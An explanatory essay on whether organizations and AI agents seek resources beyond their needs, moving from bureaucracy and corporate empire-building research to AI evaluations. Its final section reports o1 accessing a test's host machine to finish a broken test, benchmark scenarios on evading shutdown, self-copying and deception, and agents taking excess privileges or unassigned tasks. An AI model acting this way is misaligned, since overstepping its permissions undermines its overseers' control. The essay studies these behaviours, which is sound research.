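Thompson argued that managers try to protect an organization's core work from surprises, a practice he called buffering. A stockpile is a cheap buffer. If supplies are too unreliable for a stockpile to be enough, managers expand the organization to take in whatever threatens the core work. A steel mill might buy the mine that supplies its ore, but it has no similar reason to buy the bakery that supplies its canteen, because late bread doesn't stop the furnaces. The theory therefore predicts both whether and where an organization will expand.

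Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding text of resource dependence theory, argues that dependence on others puts an organization in a weak position when it badly needs a resource, someone else decides who gets it, and there are few other sources. A manufacturer that relies on loans from one bank has to care what the bank thinks. It could look for a second lender, invite a banker onto its board, or try to merge with a cash-rich company.

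Each solution can create new obligations. A manufacturer's banker, for example, will expect a say in how the manufacturer spends its money. An organization with several good suppliers may do better to leave things as they are.

### What studies of firms found

*Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* (Drees and Heugens, 2013) combines the results of earlier research on these arrangements. The published abstract reports 157 tests. The figures below come from the accepted manuscript, which used 147 studies, seven of them unpublished.

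Drees and Heugens asked whether dependent organizations formed more links with others, and whether those links were correlated with autonomy, legitimacy and performance. They defined autonomy as freedom to use internal resources without regard to partners' demands. Legitimacy here means a reputation for acting properly, and performance means profits or market value. The table gives the average correlations.

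| Arrangement | Resource dependence | Autonomy | Legitimacy | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared directors | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Alliances | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Joint ventures | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Producing supplies in-house | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The correlations with dependence are all in the predicted direction but small, and even 0.17 corresponds to only about 3 percent of the variation. Drees and Heugens reply that other leading theories of organizations do no better. Pfeffer himself had called the theory an appealing metaphor, and Wry (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, found some support for that description in how management researchers had used the theory.

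Drees and Heugens also estimated all the links together, controlling for differences such as size and age. Alliances and shared directors were associated with more autonomy, with coefficients of 0.21 and 0.19. Producing supplies in-house had a coefficient of only 0.04. Joint ventures and mergers showed no significant association, even though buying a company is the most direct way to acquire its resources. One reason for the difference may be that a firm can leave an alliance much more easily than it can undo a merger.

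Autonomy was associated with better performance (0.12), but legitimacy had no significant association with performance (0.02). Drees and Heugens concluded that organizations may seek social acceptance even when it brings no economic benefit. The gain from autonomy is also modest. Alliances have an indirect link to performance through autonomy of about 0.025 (0.21 × 0.12), compared with a direct link of 0.21. For shared directors, the indirect link through autonomy is about 0.023 and the direct link is −0.13, so on balance firms with more shared directors did worse.

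Some of the findings may depend heavily on how researchers measured things. One measure of legitimacy was having many powerful partners, so alliances were almost guaranteed to appear to increase legitimacy. Successful firms may also attract allies more easily, in which case performance would explain the alliances.

Stricter American merger guidelines provided a further test when they took effect in 1992 and mergers became less profitable. If firms use mergers to secure resources, they should switch to other methods when mergers become harder. Dependent firms did form more alliances, joint ventures and board links, but they didn't merge less often, so they seem to have added methods rather than switched.

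Most of these studies concern firms. A government agency can't acquire the legislature that funds it, so it has to gain independence in other ways, sometimes by turning down work.

### Work the FBI didn't want

James Q. Wilson thought that public executives cared most about autonomy, ahead of larger budgets, new powers and more employees. By autonomy he meant an organization's control over its own tasks and methods, free of rivals and close supervision. The New York Sun's *James Q. Wilson Offers Warning On Mueller & Co* quotes this view from *The Investigators*, his 1978 book on the FBI and narcotics agents. An agency gains autonomy by earning so much goodwill that attacking it becomes risky. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), Wilson advised executives to avoid tasks that were far from their agency's central mission or would make enemies.

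The FBI's reluctance to investigate drug crime is his best-known example. J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the bureau from 1924 until his death in 1972, kept it out of narcotics work. The usual explanation is that drug cases expose agents to large bribes, and a scandal would have damaged the bureau's reputation. The Kirkus review of *The Investigators* mentions Hoover's wish to keep agents from temptation in connection with the bureau's preference for "gangster" cases over white-collar crime and crime syndicates.

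Hoover's policy didn't last. In 1982 the attorney general gave the FBI authority over drug offences alongside the Drug Enforcement Administration. Even so, Reason's *Getting Down to Details*, a review of Wilson's 1989 book, lists the FBI as "a reluctant participant in the drug war". The reluctance therefore seems to have continued after Hoover, which makes it harder to attribute to him alone.

Hoover's motives are harder to establish than the dates. Honest agents are useful for solving crimes, so refusing narcotics work may have protected the FBI's mission, but it may also have protected his own position. He didn't oppose growth in general, since he took on a great deal of counter-espionage work in the 1930s. Both a sensible empire builder and an official who wanted resources only as a means to the mission would choose carefully among new tasks.

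According to Wilson's history of American agencies, big-city postmasters were often delighted that they no longer had to deal with hundreds of job seekers after civil service reform began in 1883. Niskanen had listed patronage among the things officials want, but these postmasters had found it a nuisance.

Amos Kendall, Postmaster General under Andrew Jackson, gave up control over money to prevent corruption. He let the Treasury audit his accounts and persuaded Congress to pass a law sending the Post Office's revenue to the Treasury. Someone who wanted a large budget or autonomy should have fought such a law. But Kendall insisted on personally signing almost every important document, so he still wanted control over his own staff.

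An agency may seek more resources when its central task is in trouble. Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration* reports that after an intruder ran through much of the White House in 2014, the Secret Service first responded by suggesting that it needed more resources. More guards might well have helped, but the request also directed some of the blame towards whoever had set the budget.

### Military services and a reputation for competence

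Morton Halperin, a former defence official, argued in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) that the members of each military service have an idea of its "essence", the work they consider most important, and defend that work above all. Air Force officers, for example, cared much more about combat aircraft than about transporting the Army's soldiers. Halperin also argued that members of a service may prefer a smaller budget that they control to a larger one that comes with interference.

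But a service that cared little about a task sometimes still objected when a rival took it on. The Air Force objected to the Army's growing fleet of aircraft. Under a 1966 deal, the Army handed over its larger transport planes, and the Air Force gave up most of its claims to helicopters. Each service accepted limits on its jurisdiction in return for fewer disputes over what it kept.

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter explained how some agencies won the freedom to make such choices. He studied the US Post Office and the departments of Agriculture and the Interior between 1862 and 1928. On his account, an agency is autonomous when politicians defer to it even though they would prefer something else. They defer when the agency has a reputation for doing valuable work that nobody else can do, and has supporters from many different groups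 who would object if politicians interfered.

An agency can have both autonomy and growth. Gifford Pinchot's foresters in the Department of Agriculture had autonomy, and in 1905 Congress transferred the national forest reserves to them from the Department of the Interior. An agency that turns down a risky task may protect the reputation that brings it a much larger task ten years later.

### Why give away most of a department?

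Patrick Dunleavy explained why officials might want to shrink their agencies permanently. In *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, Dunleavy (1985) complained that Niskanen used "budget" in more than one sense. His own theory distinguishes three kinds of budget. The core budget pays for an agency's own staff, offices and equipment. The bureau budget also includes payments to private firms and households, such as contracts and welfare benefits. The programme budget adds money the agency passes on to other public bodies.

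Suppose a ministry spends £100 million on its own operations, pays £400 million to contractors and households, and passes £2 billion to local councils. Its core budget is £100 million, its bureau budget £500 million and its programme budget £2.5 billion. If the councils' grant rises by £500 million, the programme budget grows by a fifth, but the ministry gets no new staff or better offices.

Junior staff gain most from a larger core budget, because it creates jobs and chances of promotion. Senior officials already have secure jobs, and managing thousands of clerks brings them mostly trouble. They gain mainly from the rest of the bureau budget, because awarding large contracts brings patronage and prestige.

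An official who would benefit from a larger budget may still not campaign for it. Dunleavy reasoned that campaigning is worthwhile only if the benefit, multiplied by the chance that her own effort will make the difference, outweighs the effort. If she values the benefit at 10 and avoiding the effort at 1, a 5 percent chance of tipping the decision gives her an expected benefit of only 0.5, so she does better not to campaign. Improving her own job is usually a better use of her time.

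Dunleavy therefore expected senior officials to redesign their agencies to make their own work more attractive, even if the agencies shrink. He called this bureau-shaping. He assumed that senior officials like advising ministers in small, elite offices close to power. They can get more of this work by moving large routine functions, such as paying benefits, into separate organizations or contracting them out.

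A cut can improve the work of the people who remain, as it did in British public housing. In 1966–67, when building was at its peak, local authority architects designed about half of new council homes and left the rest to private firms. By 1973 the programme was half the size, and they designed 75 percent of it, though they produced fewer designs in total. Birmingham's architects had spent the boom drafting and supervising contracts, but by the mid-1970s they were again designing most of the city's council housing.

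### Did British officials shape the Next Steps reforms?

Margaret Thatcher's government launched the Next Steps reforms in 1988. The reforms moved work such as paying benefits into semi-autonomous executive agencies, each with its own chief executive and performance targets. The ministries kept most of the policy work, so the reforms looked like a good example of bureau-shaping.

In *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) tested Dunleavy's argument against interviews with 77 serving and retired senior officials from four departments. If he was right, the officials should have preferred policy work to management, encouraged the reforms, and ended up with more time for policy.

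The interviews supported none of these predictions very well. Some officials enjoyed management, and many thought running the policy process was itself a management job. No interviewee claimed that the civil service had initiated the reforms. Peter Kemp, who ran the project, remembered that his colleagues had received the plan with "a dull thud". Some Home Office officials opposed making the Prison Service an agency because they thought prisons were central to the department and didn't want to lose the jobs there.

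Over 80 percent of those interviewed thought permanent secretaries, the top officials in each department, had more management work after the reforms. None thought permanent secretaries had a larger role in policy. One interviewee estimated that the share of his time spent on policy had fallen from about 50 percent to less than 30 percent, and welcomed the change.

This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials may have expected more policy work and been wrong. As in the American surveys, they may also have described their own motives too favorably. But Marsh and colleagues made a good point that senior officials resisted separate agencies when a government committee proposed them in 1968. If the idea suited them so well, they probably would not have waited twenty years for a determined prime minister.

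James (2003), in *The Perspectives, Findings about Practice and the Future Use of Executive Agencies*, compared what officials told interviewers with what they chose, and concluded instead that officials had a large say in what changed. Politicians had started the process by demanding better management. Officials could have responded by becoming hands-on managers of their existing departments, but they favoured separate agencies.

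James expected between half and three quarters of civil servants to move into agencies if officials were shaping their departments, and 95 percent if the reforms simply served the public interest. The figure in 2001 was 57 percent, while on average 70 percent of a department's senior officials worked in the parent ministry.

The staffing figures fit bureau-shaping, but ministers who wanted their advisers nearby might have produced the same division. James himself thought that the officials were motivated both by interest in their own work and by a belief that separating policy from delivery was the best way to make policy.

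Some staff in the new agencies also wanted more independence. The government privatized sixteen agencies, nearly always with considerable input from their staff. Many were prepared to leave the civil service for more freedom to respond to their customers.

### Is autonomy a means to almost any goal?

These refusals count against the idea that officials always want the largest total budget, but much less against instrumental convergence. An agency can usually do more of whatever it is trying to do if nobody can overrule it, whether it is a police force, a museum or a drug regulator. Autonomy also resembles what Bostrom called goal-content integrity, since outsiders who control an agency can change its mission. An agency that refuses money in order to stay independent may be choosing one convergent means over another.

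The argument applies equally to the staff's private aims. Staff who want interesting work and staff who want an easy day would both prefer fewer inspections. People may also come to value independence for its own sake, a form of goal displacement. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need cases in which autonomy conflicts with the mission or with the staff's comfort.

| Offer to the agency | If autonomy is a means to the mission | If autonomy is a means to a comfortable job | If autonomy is an end |
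|---|---|---|---|
| A merger that would improve results but end the agency's independence | Accepts | Accepts if the jobs remain pleasant | Refuses |
| A useful, laborious task with no outside supervision | Accepts | Refuses | Has no reason to refuse |
| Freedom from a partner whose help improves results | Refuses | Accepts if the work gets easier | Accepts |

James's account of the Benefits Agency, which paid British social security benefits, comes close to the last of these. The agency concentrated on its own targets and shared information poorly with its parent department, which harmed policy on state pensions. Its independence therefore harmed the social security system as a whole. But ministers had set the targets, so the staff may have been pursuing the mission as their superiors had defined it.

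Kendall, by contrast, gave up financial independence because he thought outside audits would make the Post Office more honest, as we would expect from someone who values autonomy only when it helps the mission. One case proves little, but researchers could look for more. They could also follow agencies for several decades after they refuse a task. If those that protect their reputations later gain more money and jurisdiction, as Pinchot's foresters did, some refusals may have been a way to grow.

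### Explaining everything by describing it differently

The convergence thesis is too flexible if any response can count in its favour. Its defenders could say that an agency that accepts money is acquiring resources, one that refuses money is protecting its autonomy, and one that gives up both has decided they weren't worth the trouble. Marsh and colleagues make a similar complaint about economic theories of officials' behaviour, citing the philosopher Brian Barry's warning that such theories "can come to explain everything by re-describing it".

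The New York Sun's article shows how easily this happens. It cites as support for Wilson's theory that the FBI's desire for autonomy might explain both its leaks about Hillary Clinton in 2016 and its later conflict with President Trump. That desire may explain both, but it would also have explained the bureau keeping quiet in 2016 to avoid making enemies.

A researcher can avoid the problem by writing down the agency's mission, how much a new task would help it, and how much control would come with the money, all before checking whether the agency accepted the task. The thesis then predicts that the agency will accept useful tasks with few conditions and refuse those whose conditions would harm the mission more than the money would help it. If agencies with very different missions regularly refused cheap, useful resources that came with no conditions, the thesis would be wrong about them.

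## Do firms grow beyond what profit requires?

A firm's mission is much easier to state than an agency's. The firm's owners usually want profit, which accountants measure every year, and if its shares trade on a stock market, investors price its prospects every day. Owners who dislike how managers run the firm can sell their shares, sue, or elect directors who will replace the managers. An outsider can also buy enough shares to take control and dismiss the managers, even if they oppose the purchase (a hostile takeover).

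If firms still grow larger than profit requires, vague missions and sponsors who don't know what they are buying can't explain all such growth. Managers engage in empire building when they expand a firm beyond the size that serves its owners. They bear little of the loss because they rarely own much of the firm. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) note in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* that 90 percent of chief executives in a sample of large American companies owned less than 5 percent of their company. An executive who owns 2 percent and wastes $100 million of the firm's money loses only $2 million, and may gain something he values more.

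### Preferring sales to profit

The economist William Baumol proposed in 1959 that managers of large firms try to maximize sales revenue, as long as profit stays high enough to satisfy shareholders. To illustrate this with the curves from Niskanen's first example, suppose a firm can sell Q units at a price of 200 − Q each, and its total cost is 75Q + 0.25Q². Its profit is 125Q − 1.25Q², which is largest at 50 units.

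Now suppose the manager cares about sales but must earn a profit of 2,000. Setting 125Q − 1.25Q² equal to 2,000 gives 20 or 80 units, and the manager picks 80 because it brings in more revenue.

| What the manager maximizes | Output | Price | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 50 | 150 | 7,500 | 4,375 | 3,125 |
| Revenue, with a profit of at least 2,000 | 80 | 120 | 9,600 | 7,600 | 2,000 |
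| Revenue, with no minimum profit | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

The last of the 80 units adds 40 to revenue and 115 to cost. Only the owners' minimum profit keeps the manager from selling 100 units for 10,000, as Miller and Moe's budget-maximizing agency head does when selling by the unit. If the owners knew that the firm could earn 3,125 and insisted on it, a manager who cared only about sales would produce the same 50 units as one who cared only about profit.

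Sales figures alone are not enough to tell which kind of manager runs the firm. If demand rose so that the firm could charge 222 − Q, a profit maximizer would expand from 50 units to 58.8 and take in about 9,600, as the sales maximizer does. But its profit would rise to 4,322, whereas the sales maximizer's expansion cuts profit to 2,000. The test of any expansion is therefore whether the extra business earns more than it costs, including what the owners could have earned by investing the money elsewhere.

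Another test is how a firm responds to higher overheads. If rent rises by 500, a profit maximizer changes nothing, because 50 units is still the most profitable output. A sales maximizer cuts output to 72.4 units and raises the price to 127.6 to cover the extra 500.

### Cash that the owners would rather have

The financial economist Michael Jensen explained that managers can fund unprofitable growth from free cash flow. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, defined this as the cash left over after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs, allowing for time and risk. Owners would like to have this cash, since by definition the firm has no profitable use for it. But paying it out leaves managers with less to control, and they may later have to raise money from investors, who will want to know what it is for.

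Jensen thought managers gained from growth because it gave them power, and research showed that their pay rose with sales. Firms also tend to reward middle managers with promotions rather than bonuses, so they need a steady supply of new positions. Dunleavy expected junior officials to want growth for much the same reason.

Jensen also cited a study by Gordon Donaldson of 12 large American firms. Donaldson concluded that their managers maximized "corporate wealth", meaning the cash, credit and other purchasing power at management's disposal, rather than the value of the firm. Donaldson's conclusion is closer to instrumental convergence than Baumol's theory is, because purchasing power helps with almost any plan a manager might later make.

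The oil industry was Jensen's main example. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, bringing the companies a great deal of cash. Consumption then fell, leaving the industry with more reserves and refineries than it needed. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, 28 percent of the total for the top 200 firms in a business magazine's survey. The industry kept exploring heavily, although one set of estimates valued what it found at 60 to 90 cents, or even less, per dollar spent. Oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker.

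Hindsight makes some of these decisions look worse than they were, and Jensen conceded that bad luck explained part of the losses. Share prices are better evidence because investors, like managers, had to judge the decisions without hindsight. In a study that Jensen cites, McConnell and Muscarella found that between 1975 and 1981 an oil company's shares tended to fall when it announced more spending on exploration and to rise when it announced less. They found the opposite for industrial firms. Investors apparently thought that expansion would be profitable in most industries but not in oil, a distinction that sales figures don't show.

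Jensen's remedy was debt. A manager can promise higher dividends and later cut them, but a firm that misses its interest payments can be taken to bankruptcy court. A firm that borrows to buy back its own shares therefore commits its managers to paying out future cash. Share prices rose by an average of 21.9 percent over two days when firms exchanged debt for common stock, and fell by 9.9 percent when they did the reverse. Taxes account for some of this, since interest is deductible. Investors may also have read the new debt as a sign that managers expected good profits.

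Jensen didn't think every firm needed this treatment. A fast-growing company with more good projects than money has no free cash flow, and it must regularly justify its plans to investors anyway. The danger is greatest in firms that earn a lot and ought to shrink. Jensen (1993), in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems*, argued that over the previous two decades companies' own controls had failed to deal with slow growth and the need to downsize.

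*Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, a 2025 review, credits Jensen's argument with transforming how economists think about payouts. The review also notes that firms at the stage when companies return cash to shareholders dominate the stock market by both value and earnings. So a great deal of cash does reach the owners, although this doesn't tell us how much more managers could have paid. Some people have claimed that Jensen recanted his ideas in the 2000s, but Stulz (2025) disputes this in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*.

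### Eleven firms that won lawsuits

Firms often invest more when they have more cash, but this doesn't show that their managers are building empires. Cash tends to arrive when business is good, which is also when expansion makes sense. A firm may also have had good projects all along but no way to pay for them. Economists had given this explanation for 49 firms that paid low dividends and whose investment closely followed their cash flow. Kaplan and Zingales (1995) examined the same firms in detail in *Do Financing Constraints Explain Why Investment is Correlated with Cash Flow?* and found reason to question their access to funds in only 15 percent of the years studied. Investment followed cash more closely in the firms that seemed less short of money, so the correlation alone doesn't establish why firms invest.

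A better test needs cash that arrives for reasons unrelated to the firm's prospects. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, used cash from lawsuits. They started with 110 American companies that had won or lost awards, then dropped those whose awards were small relative to income and those whose case might have changed their business opportunities, for example by restraining an active competitor. This left 11 winners, whose cases typically concerned a product the firm no longer made or a practice the defendant had already stopped.

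These firms had few good ways to invest the money. Investors valued the median firm at 52 percent of the book value of its assets, which suggests they expected further investment in it to lose value. Managers serving the owners should have used the money to pay dividends, buy back shares or reduce debt. They might also have paid for expensive closures that the firm couldn't previously afford.

| Change after the award | Median, as a share of the award after tax and legal fees |
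|---|---|
| Investment in existing businesses, above the earlier level | 6% |
| Purchases of other businesses | 101% |
| Dividends, above the earlier level | 0% |
| Share repurchases, above the earlier level | 15% |
| Cash pay of the top three executives, above the earlier level | 16% |
| Long-term debt | up by 15% |

The typical firm thus spent about as much on buying other businesses as it had won, and it also borrowed more. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt-collection business. It sold two of its three new businesses within two years. Blanchard and colleagues calculated that after three years the median firm was worth $31 million less than it would have been if it had put the money it invested into an account paying 10 percent. The loss is smaller on their other measures and close to zero on one.

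When firms bought back shares, they mostly bought out large outside shareholders who might have challenged the managers. Two firms paid out about half of their award in dividends, but managers and their families owned much of the stock in both firms.

The executives' 16 percent share was not a fortune, since most of the awards were small, with a median of $8.9 million. At Pennzoil, which won $2.3 billion, the executives' share was about 1 percent. Even so, the median firm paid its top three executives 84 percent more cash than before the award. Blanchard and colleagues saw little reason for this, since lawyers rather than managers win lawsuits.

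This study separates the two kinds of growth better than most, because the money came without new opportunities. Its main weakness is its small sample of eleven firms, most of them in poor shape, which can't represent all companies. Jamesbury, an equipment maker, also looks like an exception. It built a plant for its new products, and its market value rose by more than the award. Investors may have thought it had a good project but had lacked the cash.

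The firms also made large cuts. San/Bar fired 45 percent of its employees, and UNC Resources discontinued businesses that made up over 65 percent of its assets. A manager who simply wanted a large firm would have avoided these cuts. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that managers wanted the firm to survive and stay independent with themselves in charge, and that they bought unrelated businesses so the firm would have another source of income if its old business failed.

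Spending the cash may have protected them in another way. Three of the 11 firms made no significant acquisitions, and all three merged with another company or were bought within three years. A firm holding a lot of cash is more attractive to a buyer than one that has spent it on oil wells. A manager who would otherwise have left the money in the bank might therefore spend it to avoid a takeover. Selection would then favour firms that spend, although three firms are too few to establish this.

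### Does a bigger firm mean a bigger salary?

Expansion seems to raise the pay of chief executives, though it hardly raises that of federal civil servants. In *Firm Expansion and CEO Pay*, Bebchuk and Grinstein (2005) studied many kinds of decisions to enlarge a firm and found that chief executives who had expanded their firms later earned more, after allowing for the firm's performance and other characteristics. The difference was large enough to matter, and it remained when they left out firms that had made large acquisitions.

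Empire builders might hope for this, but it would also happen if boards of directors were doing their jobs. Suppose one candidate for chief executive would make a firm worth 0.1 percent more than another candidate would. Hiring the better one would add $1 million to the value of a $1 billion firm and $100 million to the value of a $100 billion firm, so large firms should outbid small ones for talent. A firm that has just expanded should also pay more, either to keep its chief executive or to attract a better one. Boyle and Rademaker faced the same difficulty with public servants.

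Allowing for performance helps a little, because the higher pay then wasn't simply a reward for good results. But it doesn't rule out the talent explanation, which depends on how much is at stake in the executive's decisions. Firm size also isn't the only influence on executive pay. Bebchuk and Grinstein (2005), in *The Growth of Executive Pay*, found that American executives' pay grew between 1993 and 2003 by much more than changes in firm size could explain. Executives could have received the rest of that increase without expanding their firms.

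Enikolopov's study found that city managers' pay didn't rise when their cities grew for reasons outside their control, which suggests that their raises rewarded good work. A similar test could be applied to chief executives. If they earned more after growth they had done nothing to produce, the raises could not be a reward for good work, but the talent explanation would still fit. Testing the talent explanation would require looking at expansions that lost money, because a board that is paying for talent shouldn't pay more to someone who has just shown poor judgement.

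Even if the talent explanation is right, an executive who knows that larger firms pay more has a reason to enlarge their own firm. The pay studies therefore show that chief executives have a motive for empire building, but not how often they act on it.

### The quiet life

When managers are freed from their owners' control, their choices should show what they want. Bertrand and Mullainathan tried to observe this using laws against hostile takeovers that thirty American states passed between 1985 and 1991. Under these "business combination" laws, a raider who bought a large stake without the board's approval had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Raiders often relied on such sales to repay their loans, so the laws made many takeovers hard to finance.

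The laws applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, a New York factory owned by a Delaware company gained protection from takeovers, while a nearby factory owned by a California company didn't, though both faced the same local economy. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared factories like these using census data on American manufacturing.

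Companies protected from raiders opened fewer factories, whereas an empire builder with less to fear from raiders should open more. They also closed fewer, and the two changes roughly cancelled out, so the companies didn't grow. Capital spending didn't change either. Wages rose by about 1 percent for production workers and about 4 percent for white-collar staff, while productivity fell and the return on capital dropped by nearly 1 percent.

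Bertrand and Mullainathan thought these managers wanted a quiet life, the corporate version of Migué and Bélanger's slack. Closing an old factory means a fight with its workers, opening a new one is a lot of trouble, and higher wages may buy peace. The economist John Hicks had made a similar remark about monopolists in 1935.

Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that performance fell after antitakeover laws passed only in industries with little competition, where wages and overheads also rose. In competitive industries the laws had no significant effect, presumably because a firm that let its costs rise would lose customers. Jensen had likewise expected managers to have the most freedom where competition was weak.

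Both studies assume that the laws made managers noticeably safer. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, argued that for many firms the laws didn't do this, or had a different effect from the one researchers supposed. One reason is that 38 states had earlier, very strict takeover laws until the Supreme Court effectively struck them down in 1982. Massachusetts, for example, had such a law from 1976 and passed its business combination law in 1989, so managers had strong protection for about half of the supposedly unprotected years in between.

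Many firms also had their own defences. With a "poison pill", a company can issue rights to every shareholder except the raider, diluting the raider's stake and making a takeover prohibitively expensive. Some companies had also asked for the laws, and Greyhound's executives practically wrote Arizona's. Bertrand and Mullainathan found this reassuring because a law written for one company is unrelated to what is happening at the others. But the company that sought the law may have been changing in other ways at the time.

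In a 2015 draft of the article, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, Karpoff and Wittry first reproduced the usual results for seven measures taken from company accounts, such as return on assets and capital spending. After they allowed for the other laws, court decisions and firms' own defences, the effect of business combination laws was no longer significant for four of the seven. For five of the seven, most of the effect came from firms that had lobbied for the laws. These tests didn't cover factory openings and closings, so they weaken the case for the quiet life hypothesis without directly contradicting it.

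Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, applied newer statistical methods designed for laws that different states adopt at different times. He found little evidence that the takeover laws had any reliable effect on firms. This fits the argument of many legal scholars that, once the courts had approved the poison pill in the mid-1980s, even a company without one was already fairly safe from takeover, because its board could adopt one whenever a raider appeared.

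If Baker is right, we learn very little from protected firms' failure to grow, because managers who gained no new freedom had no reason to change. The wage and productivity results would then need another explanation. Karpoff and Wittry think the laws did protect some firms, which makes the quiet life more plausible, but confirming it would require new tests on those firms.

The behavior of the managers who wanted a quiet life doesn't necessarily conflict with that of the lawsuit winners who bought oil wells. The lawsuit winners had new cash but still faced possible takeovers, and buying other businesses could help them stay independent. If the takeover laws worked, the managers they protected were already independent and could avoid the effort of expanding. On this reading, neither group wanted size for its own sake, and managers pursued growth only while they needed it to stay independent.

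One could test this by comparing how firms with strong and weak takeover defences spend windfalls, since the protected firms should buy less. Unprotected firms would be hard to find, because over 99 percent of mature firms have at least one of six common defences, and most have several, according to Karpoff and Wittry in *Corporate takeover defenses*.

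## Do AI agents with narrow tasks take more than the task needs?

Researchers can put the same AI agent in the same situation hundreds of times, change one detail, and count the resources it takes, which they could never do with company directors.

An AI agent takes too much when it acquires computing power, money, permissions, access or scope (the range of work it takes on) beyond what its task needs or its instructions allow. An agent that rents ten servers to resize a few photographs takes more than it needs, even if nobody told it not to. An agent that runs out of money and spends another team's budget against its instructions also takes too much, even if it needs the money. Instrumental convergence predicts the second case much more clearly than the first, because an agent that seeks resources only as a means to its goal has little reason to take ones that don't help.

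Even the raid could have other causes. The agent's training may have rewarded finishing tasks by any available route, so that it takes the money out of something like habit. The instructions may have been unclear. The agent may be imitating the human writing it was trained on, which includes stories about computers that refuse to be switched off. And if the researchers misjudged what the task needed, the agent may not have taken more than it needed.

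In September 2024, OpenAI reported in the system card (safety report) for its o1 model that a fault in one cybersecurity test had left the model without a working target. The model gained access to the computer hosting the test and used it to finish the test. OpenAI related the episode to instrumental convergence. One episode in a broken test isn't enough to tell which of the possible causes was responsible, but later tests used many more runs.

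### What models write that they would do

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), by He, Li, Wu and colleagues, introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios. A model describes what it would do in each, and another language model grades the answer. The scenarios cover evading shutdown, breaking into computers, copying itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to share its developers' aims, and deception. None of these categories is specifically about acquiring resources, although a model that copies itself or breaks into a computer gains some.

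Some of the prompts come close to asking for the behaviour they are meant to detect. In one, an AI system is organizing a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks for the system's plan, including "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice", so a model that lists a secret step may just be answering the question.

Small changes in wording also have large effects. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short endings to each scenario. The first told the model to prioritize completing its objective without interruption and to keep control of the resources it needed. The second forbade deception, resisting shutdown and similar behaviour. For the same version of the Qwen3 model, the grader flagged 82 percent of answers with the first ending and 3 percent with the second.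 This is good evidence that the model follows instructions, but without a neutral ending for comparison, it doesn't show what the model would do without either instruction.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the same scenarios to examine the effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The tasks were ones that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. If rewarding success made models seek power in general, the flagged share should have risen as training went on. Across 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, it rose from 25 percent before this training to 46 percent early on, then fell to 12 percent by the end. A larger model from the same family started at 36 percent and finished at 22.

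The rise and fall depend heavily on the grader, GPT-4o. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the same answers, the two agreed on 69 percent of them on average, and Alparslan and colleagues warn against trusting the absolute rates. At the peak, they agreed on only 55 percent, hardly better than guessing. Agreement was highest for the final version, at 88 percent, but GPT-4o flagged 12 percent of those answers, so agreement would be exactly 88 percent if Gemini had flagged none. The same is true of the starting version, where the graders agreed on 75 percent and GPT-4o flagged 25 percent. For both versions, the average gap between the graders' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score, as it would if Gemini had given every answer a zero. The rise and fall may therefore show only how GPT-4o's verdicts changed.

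### What agents do when they have real tools

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave agents control of an isolated Linux computer and routine jobs such as creating a user account. It measured the gap between the resources an agent acquired and the minimum the job needed. Seven models each did a sequence of ten tasks, ten times under each of four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

A grading model flagged 51 of these tasks as power-seeking. Human reviewers rejected 11 of those flags, leaving 40 tasks, or 1.4 percent of the total. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.6 percent. The reviewers checked only some of the unflagged tasks, so they may have missed a few cases. In a separate check, the grader flagged all 40 runs in which the prompt told the agent to acquire privileges and ignore signals to stop, although such blatant cases are easy to catch.

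Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it could see the list of upcoming tasks and started on them before anyone assigned them. It sometimes guessed what a task involved from its name alone. This expanded the agent's scope, but Azarm and colleagues thought much of it came from confusion rather than strategy.

The low overall rate also depends on what counts as excess. Azarm and colleagues tuned the grader to ignore unneeded administrator privileges where using them is standard practice. That makes sense for detecting dangerous behaviour, but it leaves out petty excess, where an agent habitually works with more access than the job requires.

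Power-seeking was more common on longer tasks, with a rate of 8.7 percent for tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0 percent for those that took five or fewer. Agents may seek more power when they get stuck, but a long attempt also gives them more chances to do something a grader will flag.

Some runs included a warning that the agent would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. The warning did not raise the average rate, which was 1 percent with the warning alone and 2 percent without it. Claude Opus 4.6 often responded by going back to fix tasks it had failed, and gave the threshold as its reason. It did not take extra privileges to do this. The extra work was arguably part of the job, since the warning had made the pass rate matter.

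### Separating need from permission

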